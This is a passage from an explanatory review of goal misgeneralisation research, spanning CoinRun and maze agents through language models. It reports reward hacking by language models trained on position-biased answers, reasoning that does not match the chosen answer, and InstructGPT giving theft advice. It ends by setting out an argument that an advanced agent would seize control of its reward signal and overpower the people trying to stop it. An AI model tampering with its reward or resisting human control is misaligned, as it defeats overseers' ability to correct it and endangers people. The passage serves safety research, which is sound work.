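| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 99.99% |
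| Wanders until it meets a memorised path | 72 | 69 | 6.7% |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 99.99% |

The test correctly separates the wrong goal in the second row from the lost skill in the third. It is impractical for anything much larger, because the sums become too long and nobody knows what weights to give the possible goals. Langosco and colleagues instead watched the agents in their video-game experiments and looked for a plausible goal that fitted their behaviour.

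### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

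The training levels varied a great deal, but the coin's position, which would have separated the two goals, did not. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the failure became much less common, and more randomisation reduced it further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, which was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in a level.

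An agent that runs right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so both teams also tested agents with an invisible coin. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it, while Shah and colleagues found almost no difference. The agents were close to indifferent to the coin, though perhaps not completely.

### One agent with two proxies

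These agents had an actor and a critic that learned together. The actor chose the moves, and the critic estimated the expected return from each state. Training used that estimate as the baseline for judging the actor's moves.

Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin. The critic's value estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then let the agent pass through the wall at the end. In all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. If the actor had been pursuing what the critic valued, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it.

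The actor had learned something like "move right" and the critic something like "be at the end wall", although both had learned from the same correct reward. Checking the critic is therefore not enough, because the actor might still have run past the coin even if the critic had valued it correctly.

### Corners, colours and keys

In a second game, a mouse searches a maze for cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to control the mouse with the cheese always in the upper right corner. When they then put the cheese in random places, the mouse still went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese anywhere within a region around that corner. These agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, probably because heading for the corner was still roughly the right way to reach cheese near it.

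In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found that one of these agents often reached the cheese even when it had to leave the path to the corner. During training, the cheese had been anywhere in a five-by-five region in the corner. They tested the agent in about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner split, and it reached the cheese in about 71% of them. Cheese that was close in a straight line attracted it more, even after they controlled for the number of steps needed to get there.

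Another version of the maze tested appearance instead of position. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem). Langosco and colleagues concluded that the agent had generalised by colour rather than shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of this maze and reached a more specific explanation. Each agent receives a picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light. Yellow is bright in both the red and the green grids, so an agent can find a yellow line with either. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a green line, many agents chose the line, presumably because they had learned to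 look in the green grid. Other agents, whose training differed only in the random numbers used at the start, chose the gem. An apparent preference for colour or shape may therefore be an arbitrary choice of grid.

The third game is a maze of keys and chests. The agent earns reward only by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the test reversed this ratio, the agent still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the detour delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was carrying.

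This agent's exact goal is hard to determine. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which tests a method for preventing such failures, counts how many keys the agent carries instead of defining a proxy goal for this game.

### Following a partner into penalties

Shah and colleagues use a broader definition that applies to any learning system. They count a model as capable of a task if a little tuning would make it do the task well. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the model could achieve the intended goal in a new situation, but its behaviour fits a different goal. If the model could not have achieved the intended goal there, they call the failure a loss of capability.

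The main example from Shah and colleagues is an agent in a three-dimensional world that must visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know. It receives a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, a partner often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that used a wrong order, the agent kept following, incurred repeated penalties and scored far worse than if it had moved at random. Its inputs included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to detect the problem.

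When researchers turned the agent's view upside down instead, it got stuck. This loss of skill reduced its reward much less than pursuing the wrong goal did, because an agent that does nothing earns about zero.

In another example, the agent's own success creates the unfamiliar situation. The agent earns reward for apples and loses it when monsters catch it. It can also pick up shields, which destroy monsters but earn no reward. Shah and colleagues trained it in 25-step episodes, when monsters are almost always around and shields are useful. In 200-step episodes, it destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it should have been collecting apples. Agents trained in 100-step episodes met situations without monsters during training and did not make this mistake.

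Continued training can correct the problem, but perhaps too late. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became skilled, it usually cut down every tree, and it earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where a bare forest could not grow back, the agent still cut down every tree, and further learning could not help.

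### Examples in language models

Shah and colleagues also tested Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They prompted it with ten example dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when given 6 + 2, it output "What's 6?" The examples were consistent with both asking for whatever values are needed and always asking at least one question. Gopher learned this behavior from the prompt, without reinforcement learning.

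*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) describes a closer counterpart to CoinRun. The researchers turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and rewarded language models for correct answers. In one training set, the correct answer was always option A. On test questions with the options shuffled, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 got 82% right after ordinary training. After the biased training, it got only 31% right and chose A 94% of the time.

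Some models still did the mathematics. In one case, a model correctly calculated that two prices differed by $2, which was option D, but answered A. Another language model, used as a judge, found that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gave reasoning that supported the correct answer but chose a wrong option in 66% of cases. A stricter check, which only looked for the right final number, found this in 19%. The two largest Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, mostly avoided the shortcut of choosing A. Further training on shuffled options helped, but some models still chose A too often, especially on other subjects.

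Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, ruled out lack of skill as an explanation by using the same questions under both of two labels, A and B. They first trained a small model to answer as either of two characters. "Alice" answers A questions correctly and refuses B questions, and "Bob" does the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to A questions only. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions but fell from 40% to zero on B questions, because the reward had strengthened Alice, including her refusals. The researchers built this split into the model beforehand and stress that natural failures may look different, so the result shows only that such a failure can happen.

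### Whether the coin belongs under misspecification

The coin reward was correct in every state, including those that arose only in the test. Shah and colleagues distinguish specification gaming, where the feedback is wrong, from goal misgeneralisation, where it is right but fits more than one goal. Langosco and colleagues add that an agent that games its reward scores highly on it, as the boat in the lagoon did, while an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly on the reward it trained with.

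However, in a 2020 post, Krakovna and colleagues counted "the choice of training environment" as part of the task specification. On that view, whoever put every coin at the right-hand end specified the task badly. Krakovna and three of her co-authors on the post also co-wrote the paper by Shah and colleagues, so this looks more like a change of terminology than a dispute about what happened. An online essay, *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, goes further and argues that if training successfully optimises its objective, any failure to generalise from training to use is an outer alignment failure, meaning a fault in what the designer asked for.

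The remedy depends on which part failed, as it did for the robot and its white tables. *Pop quiz*, an essay on how researchers use these labels, advises against trying to sort every failure into one of two kinds. But one test it considers, whether the feedback given in training was bad, does help identify a remedy. The designer can fix bad feedback, or, if the feedback was good, add more varied situations or change how the system generalises. By this test, CoinRun needed different levels, while the boat needed a different reward, because other courses with the same scoring could also have had lagoons.

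The choice also affects how a developer can detect the problem. If the reward can still be computed once the agent is in use, a misgeneralised goal will show up as a falling score. A gamed reward stays high, so the developer needs an independent measure of success. Checking the training feedback can reveal a faulty reward, but Mishra and colleagues point out that it would reveal no problem with their biased questions, because every rewarded answer was correct.

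Some failures cannot be clearly classified as either a wrong reward or a misgeneralised goal. *Pop quiz* describes an AI that writes code, which programmers merge into a project only if it is useful. In training they always judge correctly. Later, the AI forces people to spend all day merging useless code. If the reward was "a programmer finds this useful", it was correct and the goal misgeneralised, but if it was "someone clicks merge", the reward was wrong. Which of these applies depends on what reward the AI would have received in a situation that never arose in training. One commenter objects that this hypothetical reward cannot matter, since it had no effect on the AI that training produced. This is a good reason to classify failures by the feedback that was actually given.

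Another essay, *Outer vs inner misalignment*, suggests asking whether incorrect rewards or the way the system generalised was the main cause of a failure. This works when one cause dominates, but *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both failures can occur in the same system. A possible example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant that gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspected that its training had contained few harmful questions, so it had learned to be informative in every case. But OpenAI had told the people who compared its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such advice. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that these people had judged answers to harmful questions inconsistently.

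### Does the behaviour show a goal?

A sceptic could object that the word "goal" overstates what these experiments show. An agent that runs right may have no aim, and observers can usually invent one afterwards. The colour experiment supports this objection, because "it prefers yellow" was a reasonable description that failed when someone tried a green line.

Shah and colleagues reply that a model has a goal if its behaviour amounts to doing some task well, whether or not anything inside it represents that task. Under this definition, saying that a model has a goal is a way to predict its behaviour, and the prediction can be wrong. If the CoinRun agent wanted to reach the wall, it should have stopped there. It did not stop, so "it moves right" predicted its behaviour correctly and "it wants to reach the wall" did not.

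Mini and colleagues offer a stronger reply for the maze agent because they examined its network. They found that 11 of the 128 groups of values at one layer tracked the position of the cheese. Replacing those values with ones from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the replacements came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. Changing a single value out of 32,768 could often send the agent to a chosen part of the maze. So this agent does contain something that represents a target and guides its movements. But that representation only partly controls where the agent goes, and the agent has several such tendencies that depend on the maze, so "goal" is too simple a description.

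The objection is stronger for the models that always answer A. A fixed rule explains their behaviour perfectly, so by Langosco's test they are devices. The CoinRun agent used its skill at jumping and dodging to reach the wrong place, whereas the model that calculated $2 did not use its mathematics when it chose an answer. Mishra and colleagues call the model's behaviour goal misgeneralisation, and it has the same cause as the CoinRun agent's failure, but it is weak evidence that language models acquire unintended goals and pursue them skilfully.

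### What small games can say about large models

Most of the agents above are tiny by current standards, and researchers designed most of the environments to produce the failure, so Shah and colleagues admit that their examples reveal little about how often it happens. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023), a researcher calls the evidence for goal-directed systems weaker than other parts of the case for existential risk. The paper also includes a remark that how systems will generalise is notoriously hard to predict.

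The main reply is that if two goals earn the same reward throughout training, the reward cannot favour one over the other, however large the model is. Which goal the model learns then depends on something else, such as what it learned earlier or which goal is easier to learn. This could help the designer, because a large language model has already learned a lot about what people usually mean, and the larger Qwen models did resist the shortcut. But Mishra and colleagues found that size alone did not determine which models were vulnerable across the families they tested.

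The remedy that worked in CoinRun may also be harder to apply to large models. The experimenters knew to vary the coin's position because they knew it mattered. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange one woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met her friends in restaurants. The goals "book what she prefers" and "book a restaurant" fit its training equally well. When the pandemic arrives and she asks for a video call, the assistant tries to talk her into a restaurant meal. A developer who had thought of this beforehand could have prevented it with a few examples of video calls, but a general-purpose assistant's training contains countless other features that never change. Shah and colleagues suggest measuring what fraction of these features cause this failure when they do change.

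## Which of several possible goals training produces

When two goals earn the same reward throughout training, the agent's goal is underdetermined, meaning that the reward is consistent with either one. Training still produces one particular agent, so something other than the reward must determine its goal. Possible factors include how rarely training separates the goals, how simple each goal is for the network to learn, how soon each starts to earn reward, and what the agent learned earlier.

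### Goals that earn the same reward

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines goal-environment ambiguity as the case where two reward functions, U and Ũ, have the same set of optimal policies under every condition developers use in training. For example, a maze whose cheese is always in the corner is ambiguous between "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner", because every shortest route to one is a shortest route to the other.

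Suppose that, under some condition outside training, every policy that is optimal for Ũ performs very badly according to U. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in this case, a training method that can output any agent that is optimal in training can output one that misgeneralises its goal, because an agent that pursues Ũ everywhere is optimal in training.

Their paper is about training AI systems to report their beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things that people cannot check. In one example, developers train a model to predict whether code is correct, using an engineer's verdicts as labels. Every verdict in the training set is right. The model could learn to predict whether the code is correct or whether the engineer would call it correct, and either would score perfectly in training. The two predictions differ only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

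A few wrong verdicts from the engineer would resolve the ambiguity in favor of the wrong goal, which is predicting the engineer's verdicts instead of the truth. If the engineer's mistakes follow a pattern that the model can learn, predicting the verdicts earns more reward, and every fully capable agent will predict them.

The proof assumes that the training method does not favour any agent over others that do equally well. Real methods do favour some solutions over others, which is called inductive bias. So the result shows that a correct reward does not guarantee the right goal, but it does not show how often training produces the wrong one.

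### When the revealing situations are rare

Strict ambiguity ends as soon as one training maze has its cheese somewhere else, but a single maze may have almost no effect on what the agent learns. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* makes this precise for agents that train on many levels, where a level is one complete layout of walls, mouse and cheese. It sorts levels by comparing a proxy goal with the true one:

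- In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal.
- In a C-distinguishing level, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best true return by more than C.

Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and β their share in use, with all other levels non-distinguishing. Returns lie between 0 and 1. Training rarely finds the best policy, so let ε be the largest shortfall in return at which it may stop.

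Theorem 1 concerns training to maximise average return, the usual aim. If α is at most ε, some policy comes within ε of the best training return, but in deployment it maximises the proxy return and falls short of the best true return by more than βC.

Suppose α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.9 and C = 0.8. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses nothing in 99% of training levels and at most 1 in the rest, so its average loss is at most 0.01. This is within the permitted 0.02, so training may stop there. In use, the mouse loses more than 0.8 in 90% of levels, so its average loss is above 0.72.

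If 5% of training levels were distinguishing, the same mouse would lose more than 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 in training. This exceeds 0.02, so training would have to continue. The designer can therefore raise α or train to a smaller ε. Like the result on ambiguity, the theorem shows that a bad policy can pass, but not how likely training is to find it.

Theorem 2 concerns a different aim, minimax expected regret. For each policy, an imagined adversary picks the mixture of levels on which the policy's regret is greatest, and training aims to minimize that regret. According to the theorem, any policy within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best true return in use. With ε = 0.02, the shortfall is at most 0.02, whatever the values of α and β.

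The adversary could have picked the mixture of levels the agent meets in use, so the agent's regret on that mixture cannot exceed its regret against the adversary. A policy that sees the whole level could in principle act optimally in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. If the agent cannot see the whole level, the bound grows by the regret that no single policy could avoid. It also grows if the adversary only approximates the worst mixture.

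An adversary that chose mazes for low return instead of high regret would not give the same protection. It could choose a maze whose cheese is walled off, where every policy earns zero return and the agent has nothing to learn. Regret is zero in such a maze, so a regret-maximising adversary would instead choose one where the agent ignores cheese it could have reached.

### Regret-based training in practice

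*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tests the idea in three grid worlds. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner of a maze. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, so the mouse may learn to seek the dish. The third is a version of the game with keys and chests. The share of training levels that distinguish between the possible goals ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

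Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels still produced the wrong goal in the corner and key games unless at least about 10% of levels distinguished the intended goal from the proxy. In the dish game, 1% was enough, and in CoinRun 2% had been. Because the required share varies between games, a developer who does not know which proxy to expect cannot rely on adding a fixed percentage of unusual cases. Much longer training helped only slightly in the dish game.

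The regret-based methods store levels on which the agent seems to have the most to gain, and train on those more often. One method only reuses randomly drawn levels, while another also edits them to make similar ones. In the corner game, all versions learned the right goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with far fewer. The most successful version combined level editing with an exact calculation of the best possible return. It was robust in every game, even when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

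The weaker versions failed once distinguishing levels became too rare, because they could not reuse a level they had never drawn. When there were no such levels, the editing method succeeded only if its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner.

A different failure occurred in the game with keys and chests. Outside a toy game, developers usually cannot calculate the best possible return, so the practical versions estimated it from the highest return the agent had achieved on the level. Chests were scarce in the distinguishing levels, and the agent seldom did well there by chance. Its best score was therefore too low, which made its regret appear small, so the method underused these levels. Level editing with this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

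The approach also assumes that developers can train in levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy once they find them, though they need not know the proxy in advance. It also assumes that the reward is correct in those levels. Designers often overlook rare situations, so a reward that is reliable in ordinary mazes may be less reliable in the rare levels this method depends on.

### Why simpler policies can come first

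Rarity explains why a proxy can survive training, but not why an agent would learn it. Langosco and colleagues suggested that training favours simple goals. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals et al., 2026) turns this idea into a formula for an idealised learner. Its measure of complexity, λ, reflects how precisely the network's parameters must be set to produce a policy. A low λ means that many nearby settings do almost equally well.

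After n episodes, the idealised learner favours the policy with the lowest value of roughly

n · G + λ · log n

where G is the policy's regret. A simple policy with more regret (G₁, λ₁) therefore beats a complex policy with less regret (G₂, λ₂) as long as

λ₂ − λ₁ > (n / log n) · (G₁ − G₂)

Suppose seeking the cheese is more complex than seeking the corner by 200 units of λ. If seeking the corner has a regret of 0.1, the learner switches to seeking the cheese after about 20,000 episodes. If the mazes that reveal the difference are ten times rarer, the regret falls to 0.01 and the switch comes after about 250,000 episodes. Rarity therefore strengthens the advantage of the simpler policy, because rare mistakes add little regret and the learner needs more experience before it switches to a more complex policy.

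The formula describes a learner that weighs all parameter settings at once, whereas ordinary training adjusts a single setting step by step. Nobody has proved that the two behave alike, so Elliott and colleagues tested the prediction in an open 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was in the top left corner in 40% of episodes and anywhere in the grid in the rest. The agents typically went through three phases:

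| Phase | Behaviour | Average complexity λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, passing through the cheese if it can | 126 |
| 3 | Heads straight for the cheese | 329 |

At each change of phase, regret dropped sharply and estimated complexity rose, as the theory predicts. An agent whose training stopped in phase 2 would have pursued the corner, even though the reward was correct and there was plenty of cheese elsewhere. But the averages come from 25 runs with settings chosen because they usually produced all three phases. When the discount factor was 0.99 instead of 0.98, many agents skipped phase 2, and with some mixtures of levels all of them did. Small changes to the training set-up can therefore determine whether a proxy appears.

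Early reward also affects which goal an agent learns. These agents learned by REINFORCE without a baseline, so an episode that ended without cheese had a return of zero and left the network unchanged. An agent that moves only up and left earns reward only when the cheese lies in that direction. Nearly all the early updates come from those mazes, and in many of them running to the corner works well.

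In a follow-up, *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) found that removing about 20 of the 14,520 possible starting arrangements reduced the share of agents that reached the cheese-seeking phase by the end of training from 91.4% to 67.0%. In the removed arrangements, the mouse starts along the top or left wall and the cheese lies on the other wall, one step from the corner. When they instead removed the mirror-image arrangements near the opposite corner, the share was 89.0%. One plausible reason the first set had a larger effect is that an agent running along the wall ends up right beside the cheese, where a single unusual move earns it a reward for leaving the corner.

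The same paper looks for changes inside the network using susceptibilities, which estimate how the complexity of one part of the network would respond if a particular starting arrangement became slightly more common. In phase 1, when the agent's moves did not depend on what it saw, these estimates already separated mazes where it could reach the cheese from mazes where it could not. At the start of phase 3, the network's processing seemed simpler for mazes that the corner policy had already solved than for the others. This difference then shrank, although the agent's behaviour barely changed.

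The evidence is mixed on whether an old corner-seeking routine survived inside the cheese-seeking agent. At the end of training, agents that had gone through the corner phase differed from those that had skipped it. But the difference was no longer statistically significant when Elliott and colleagues compared the agents 6,000 updates after each had entered phase 3. In another test, they altered the network's internal values to turn the agent away from the cheese. If the old routine had survived, agents that had gone through the corner phase should have shown a stronger imbalance between directions, but they showed a weaker one.

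### Early goals that persist

The effect of earlier training is easier to see when the rewarded goal changes. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes. Some agents had a single training stage with one goal, such as a red cross. Others had a second stage with a different goal, such as a red diamond. Some mazes also contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward.

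The researchers then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, running 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 test objects. These objects included a colour and two shapes that had never been training goals. In most pairs, training had not rewarded choosing one object over the other, so the agents could have behaved erratically.

The agents' choices were fairly coherent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent and predicted that the agent would more often reach the higher-scoring object in a pair. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

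The scores also show that shape generally mattered more to the agents than colour, and that crosses mattered most. An agent trained to reach a red cross went for crosses more than for red objects, while one trained to reach a red diamond went mainly for red objects. Black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least effect. Langosco's maze agent had followed colour instead of shape, so which feature an agent follows probably depends on the images and the network.

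Goals from the first stage often persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds, even though the second stage rewarded neither feature.

When the two goals shared a feature, the first stage also limited what the agent learned in the second. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, the agent was even more attracted to red, but much less attracted to crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross. It could already reach the new goal by looking for red, so it had little reason to learn about crosses. Reversing the stages could substantially change the agent's final preferences, but order had no strong effect when the goals shared no feature.

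### Predicting goals from the training history

Brown and Young then tried to predict these preferences without looking inside the agents. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces a network of 4.8 million parameters with ten adjustable numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes. It works as follows:

1. The ten numbers determine a value for each colour and shape. An object's value v is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape.
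2. These values determine the predicted choices. With objects A and B in the maze, the probability of reaching A first is e^v(A) / (e^v(A) + e^v(B) + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.
3. The method simulates each training stage. In 100 small steps, it changes the ten numbers to increase p + τh(p), where p is the probability of reaching the rewarded goal. The term h(p) is largest when p is one half, so it stops p from rising all the way to 1. The final numbers from one stage become the starting numbers for the next.
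4. A table of numbers called the saliency matrix sets how quickly each feature gains value and how far that gain spreads to other features. The researchers adjust this table, τ and the common starting value until the predictions fit the observed choices. These make 57 numbers in total, shared by all the agents.

A simplified case shows why order matters. Suppose all features are equally salient, gains do not spread, every value starts at zero and there are no distractors. Each stage, if it runs to completion, then raises the value of its goal to 1/τ, which is 2 when τ = 0.5.

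| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the second row, the red diamond stage gives red and diamond a value of 1 each. A red cross is then worth 1, so the second stage adds only 1 more, split equally between red and cross. The agent therefore values diamonds above crosses, even though its most recent reward was for a cross. Given a blue diamond and a blue cross, it would choose the diamond in about 62% of the runs where it reached either.

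Salience changes how the gain in value is divided between shape and colour. In the fitted model, about two thirds of the value gained from a red cross goes to the shape and one third to the colour. For a red diamond, only about 44% goes to the shape, which fits the stronger preference for red among agents trained on red diamonds.

The next table compares the full method with simpler ones. The mismatch is the average KL divergence between predicted and observed choices, so lower is better. For the last column, the researchers fitted each model only to agents trained in one stage, then used it to predict the choices of agents trained in two.

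| Model | All agents | Two-stage agents, predicted from one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| All stages at once, ignoring order | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Last stage only | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The full method predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs, again excluding near-ties. The figure was 79.0% when the researchers counted only episodes in which the agent reached one of the objects. The mismatch was 0.153 on training histories withheld from the fitting, almost the same as on the full data, so the method had not merely memorised the agents.

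The model that uses only the last stage does clearly worse, which is good evidence that earlier goals matter. Order matters less overall, since ignoring it raises the mismatch only from 0.151 to 0.153. This may be because order has a large effect only when goals share a feature, or because, as Brown and Young suggest, their model does not fully capture the effect of order.

All these agents used the same learning algorithm and the same kind of network and maze, and the researchers trained each agent only once. The method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. An agent that valued crosses only when they were red would violate this assumption.

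### From mazes to pretrained models

The results on ambiguity and on rare levels apply to networks of any size, including pretrained language models. The experiments are weaker evidence about such models, because the maze agents started with random parameters, whereas a language model starts reinforcement learning with a wide range of concepts and habits.

Brown and Young hope to understand how successive stages of training shape the goals of advanced AI systems, but they tested only maze agents. If pretraining acts like their first stage, later training would strengthen a tendency that already earns reward and leave little pressure to learn anything else. This would help if the model already tended to do what the developer intended, but would do harm if it had a different tendency that happened to earn the same reward.

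The language model with the characters Alice and Bob is a small, deliberately constructed example of the harmful case. What a model learns in pretraining may not persist, because later training can also have broad effects. For example, narrow training can spread misbehaviour to unrelated tasks.

Simplicity could also favour different goals in a pretrained model. "Go to the corner" is simpler than "find the cheese" for a network trained from scratch, but the difference may be small or even reversed for a model that already has a concept of cheese. Elliott and colleagues argue that reward models may still learn simple patterns, such as a preference for longer answers, because comparison data are limited. They also speculate that, for an agent trained in many environments, a general habit of acquiring resources might be simpler to represent than a separate strategy for each one. They did not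 measure either effect, and their method relied on an environment small enough to calculate regret exactly. Their theory also does not cover most tasks in which chance affects the outcome.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* suggests that regret-based training could become more practical as models improve, because a more capable model should be better at finding situations in which another model does badly. The method would still need a correct reward in those situations. In the code example, a clever adversary might produce the programs whose faults the engineer cannot see, but the engineer would label those programs correct, and training would reward the model for agreeing with the labels.

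## Whether trained agents pursue the reward itself

The goal of getting reward fits every training situation. A designer can move the cheese around a maze to distinguish "find the cheese" from "go to the corner", but if the reward is correct, no placement of the cheese can distinguish "find the cheese" from "do whatever earns reward". An agent that pursued reward itself would behave well as long as the reward was accurate and the agent couldn't tamper with it. Researchers disagree about whether training tends to produce such agents, and until 2026 few experiments tested this directly.

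### Reward as something in the world

The tea robot's reward comes from a pressure sensor in the tabletop, a program that scores the sensor's readings and a computer that stores the result. A robot that can move things in the room can also affect some of these parts. If it leans on the table and the sensor registers a cup, the update makes leaning more likely, just as it would have made a real delivery more likely, because the training program receives only the number.

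In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter classify reward tampering by what the agent interferes with. The agent may change the reward function, for example by altering the program that scores deliveries. If people are teaching the reward function through feedback, the agent may influence that feedback. Or it may corrupt the function's input, as the leaning robot does. This last kind overlaps with specification gaming, since a designer could describe the leaning robot either as fooling a sensor or as exploiting a badly chosen measure.

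Whether an agent has a reason to change its reward function depends on how it values the future. Let R₀ be the function it has now and R₁, R₂ and so on the functions it will have later. A planner that cares about the rewards it will actually receive adds up

R₁(s₁) + R₂(s₂) + R₃(s₃) + …

while one that judges the future by its present function adds up

R₀(s₁) + R₀(s₂) + R₀(s₃) + …

Suppose the robot can either deliver three cups in an hour, for a reward of 3, or replace its reward function with one that pays 100 for standing still. The first planner compares 100 with 3 and replaces the function. The second compares 0 with 3, because its current function pays nothing for standing still, and keeps delivering tea. Everitt and Hutter recommend the second design for this reason. But this design does not protect the sensor. If the current function counts sensor readings, the robot can still earn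 reward by leaning on the table.

### An argument from ambiguity

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would take control of its reward. They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well things are going in the world. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. Everything the agent observes fits two hypotheses about what it is rewarded for. It could be the number on the box, as the designers intend, or the number that reaches the camera. The agent could find out which is right by holding a card with a "1" on it in front of the lens.

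The argument rests on six assumptions, which in paraphrase are:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking up hypotheses about how its environment works.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no strong built-in preference for the hypothesis the designers intended over the one about the physical signal.
4. Testing the two hypotheses costs little, whichever is true.
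5. If no theoretical argument rules out some achievement, an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable opponent in a game that it is possible to win.

Under the first two assumptions, the agent notices the ambiguity and considers a test. The next two make the test worthwhile, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step and has 1,000 steps left. If the camera hypothesis is true, holding up the card would earn 1 per step instead, a total gain of about 400. If the agent gives that hypothesis a probability of only 1%, the expected gain from testing it is 4, and the agent gives up at most 0.6, the reward from one step. It would decline the test only if it gave the hypothesis a probability below about 0.15%.

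The test succeeds because the reward comes through the camera. Under the fifth assumption, there is probably a way to control the signal permanently, and under the sixth, the agent would defeat people who tried to stop it. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the outcome could be catastrophic. Even with the reward at its maximum, more energy and better defences would make an interruption slightly less likely, so the agent would never have a reason to leave any energy for us.

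The argument depends mostly on an assumption that comes before the listed ones, which is that the agent treats its own goal as an unknown fact about the world, forms hypotheses about it and plans to score well under the most likely ones. Some theoretical agents work this way, but networks trained by policy gradients, such as the CoinRun agent, need not. That agent formed no hypotheses about whether its reward came from coins, walls or a variable in the game's memory, and it ran past the coin without investigating. The third listed assumption is also doubtful for a system that has learned from human text what people usually mean.

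### Turner's reply

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, rejected the conclusion for most trained agents in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He begins with the fact that, in a policy-gradient method, a reward changes the network to make certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. On this view, a reward is less like a goal than a chisel that shapes the agent's habits of thought, which may or may not concern reward.

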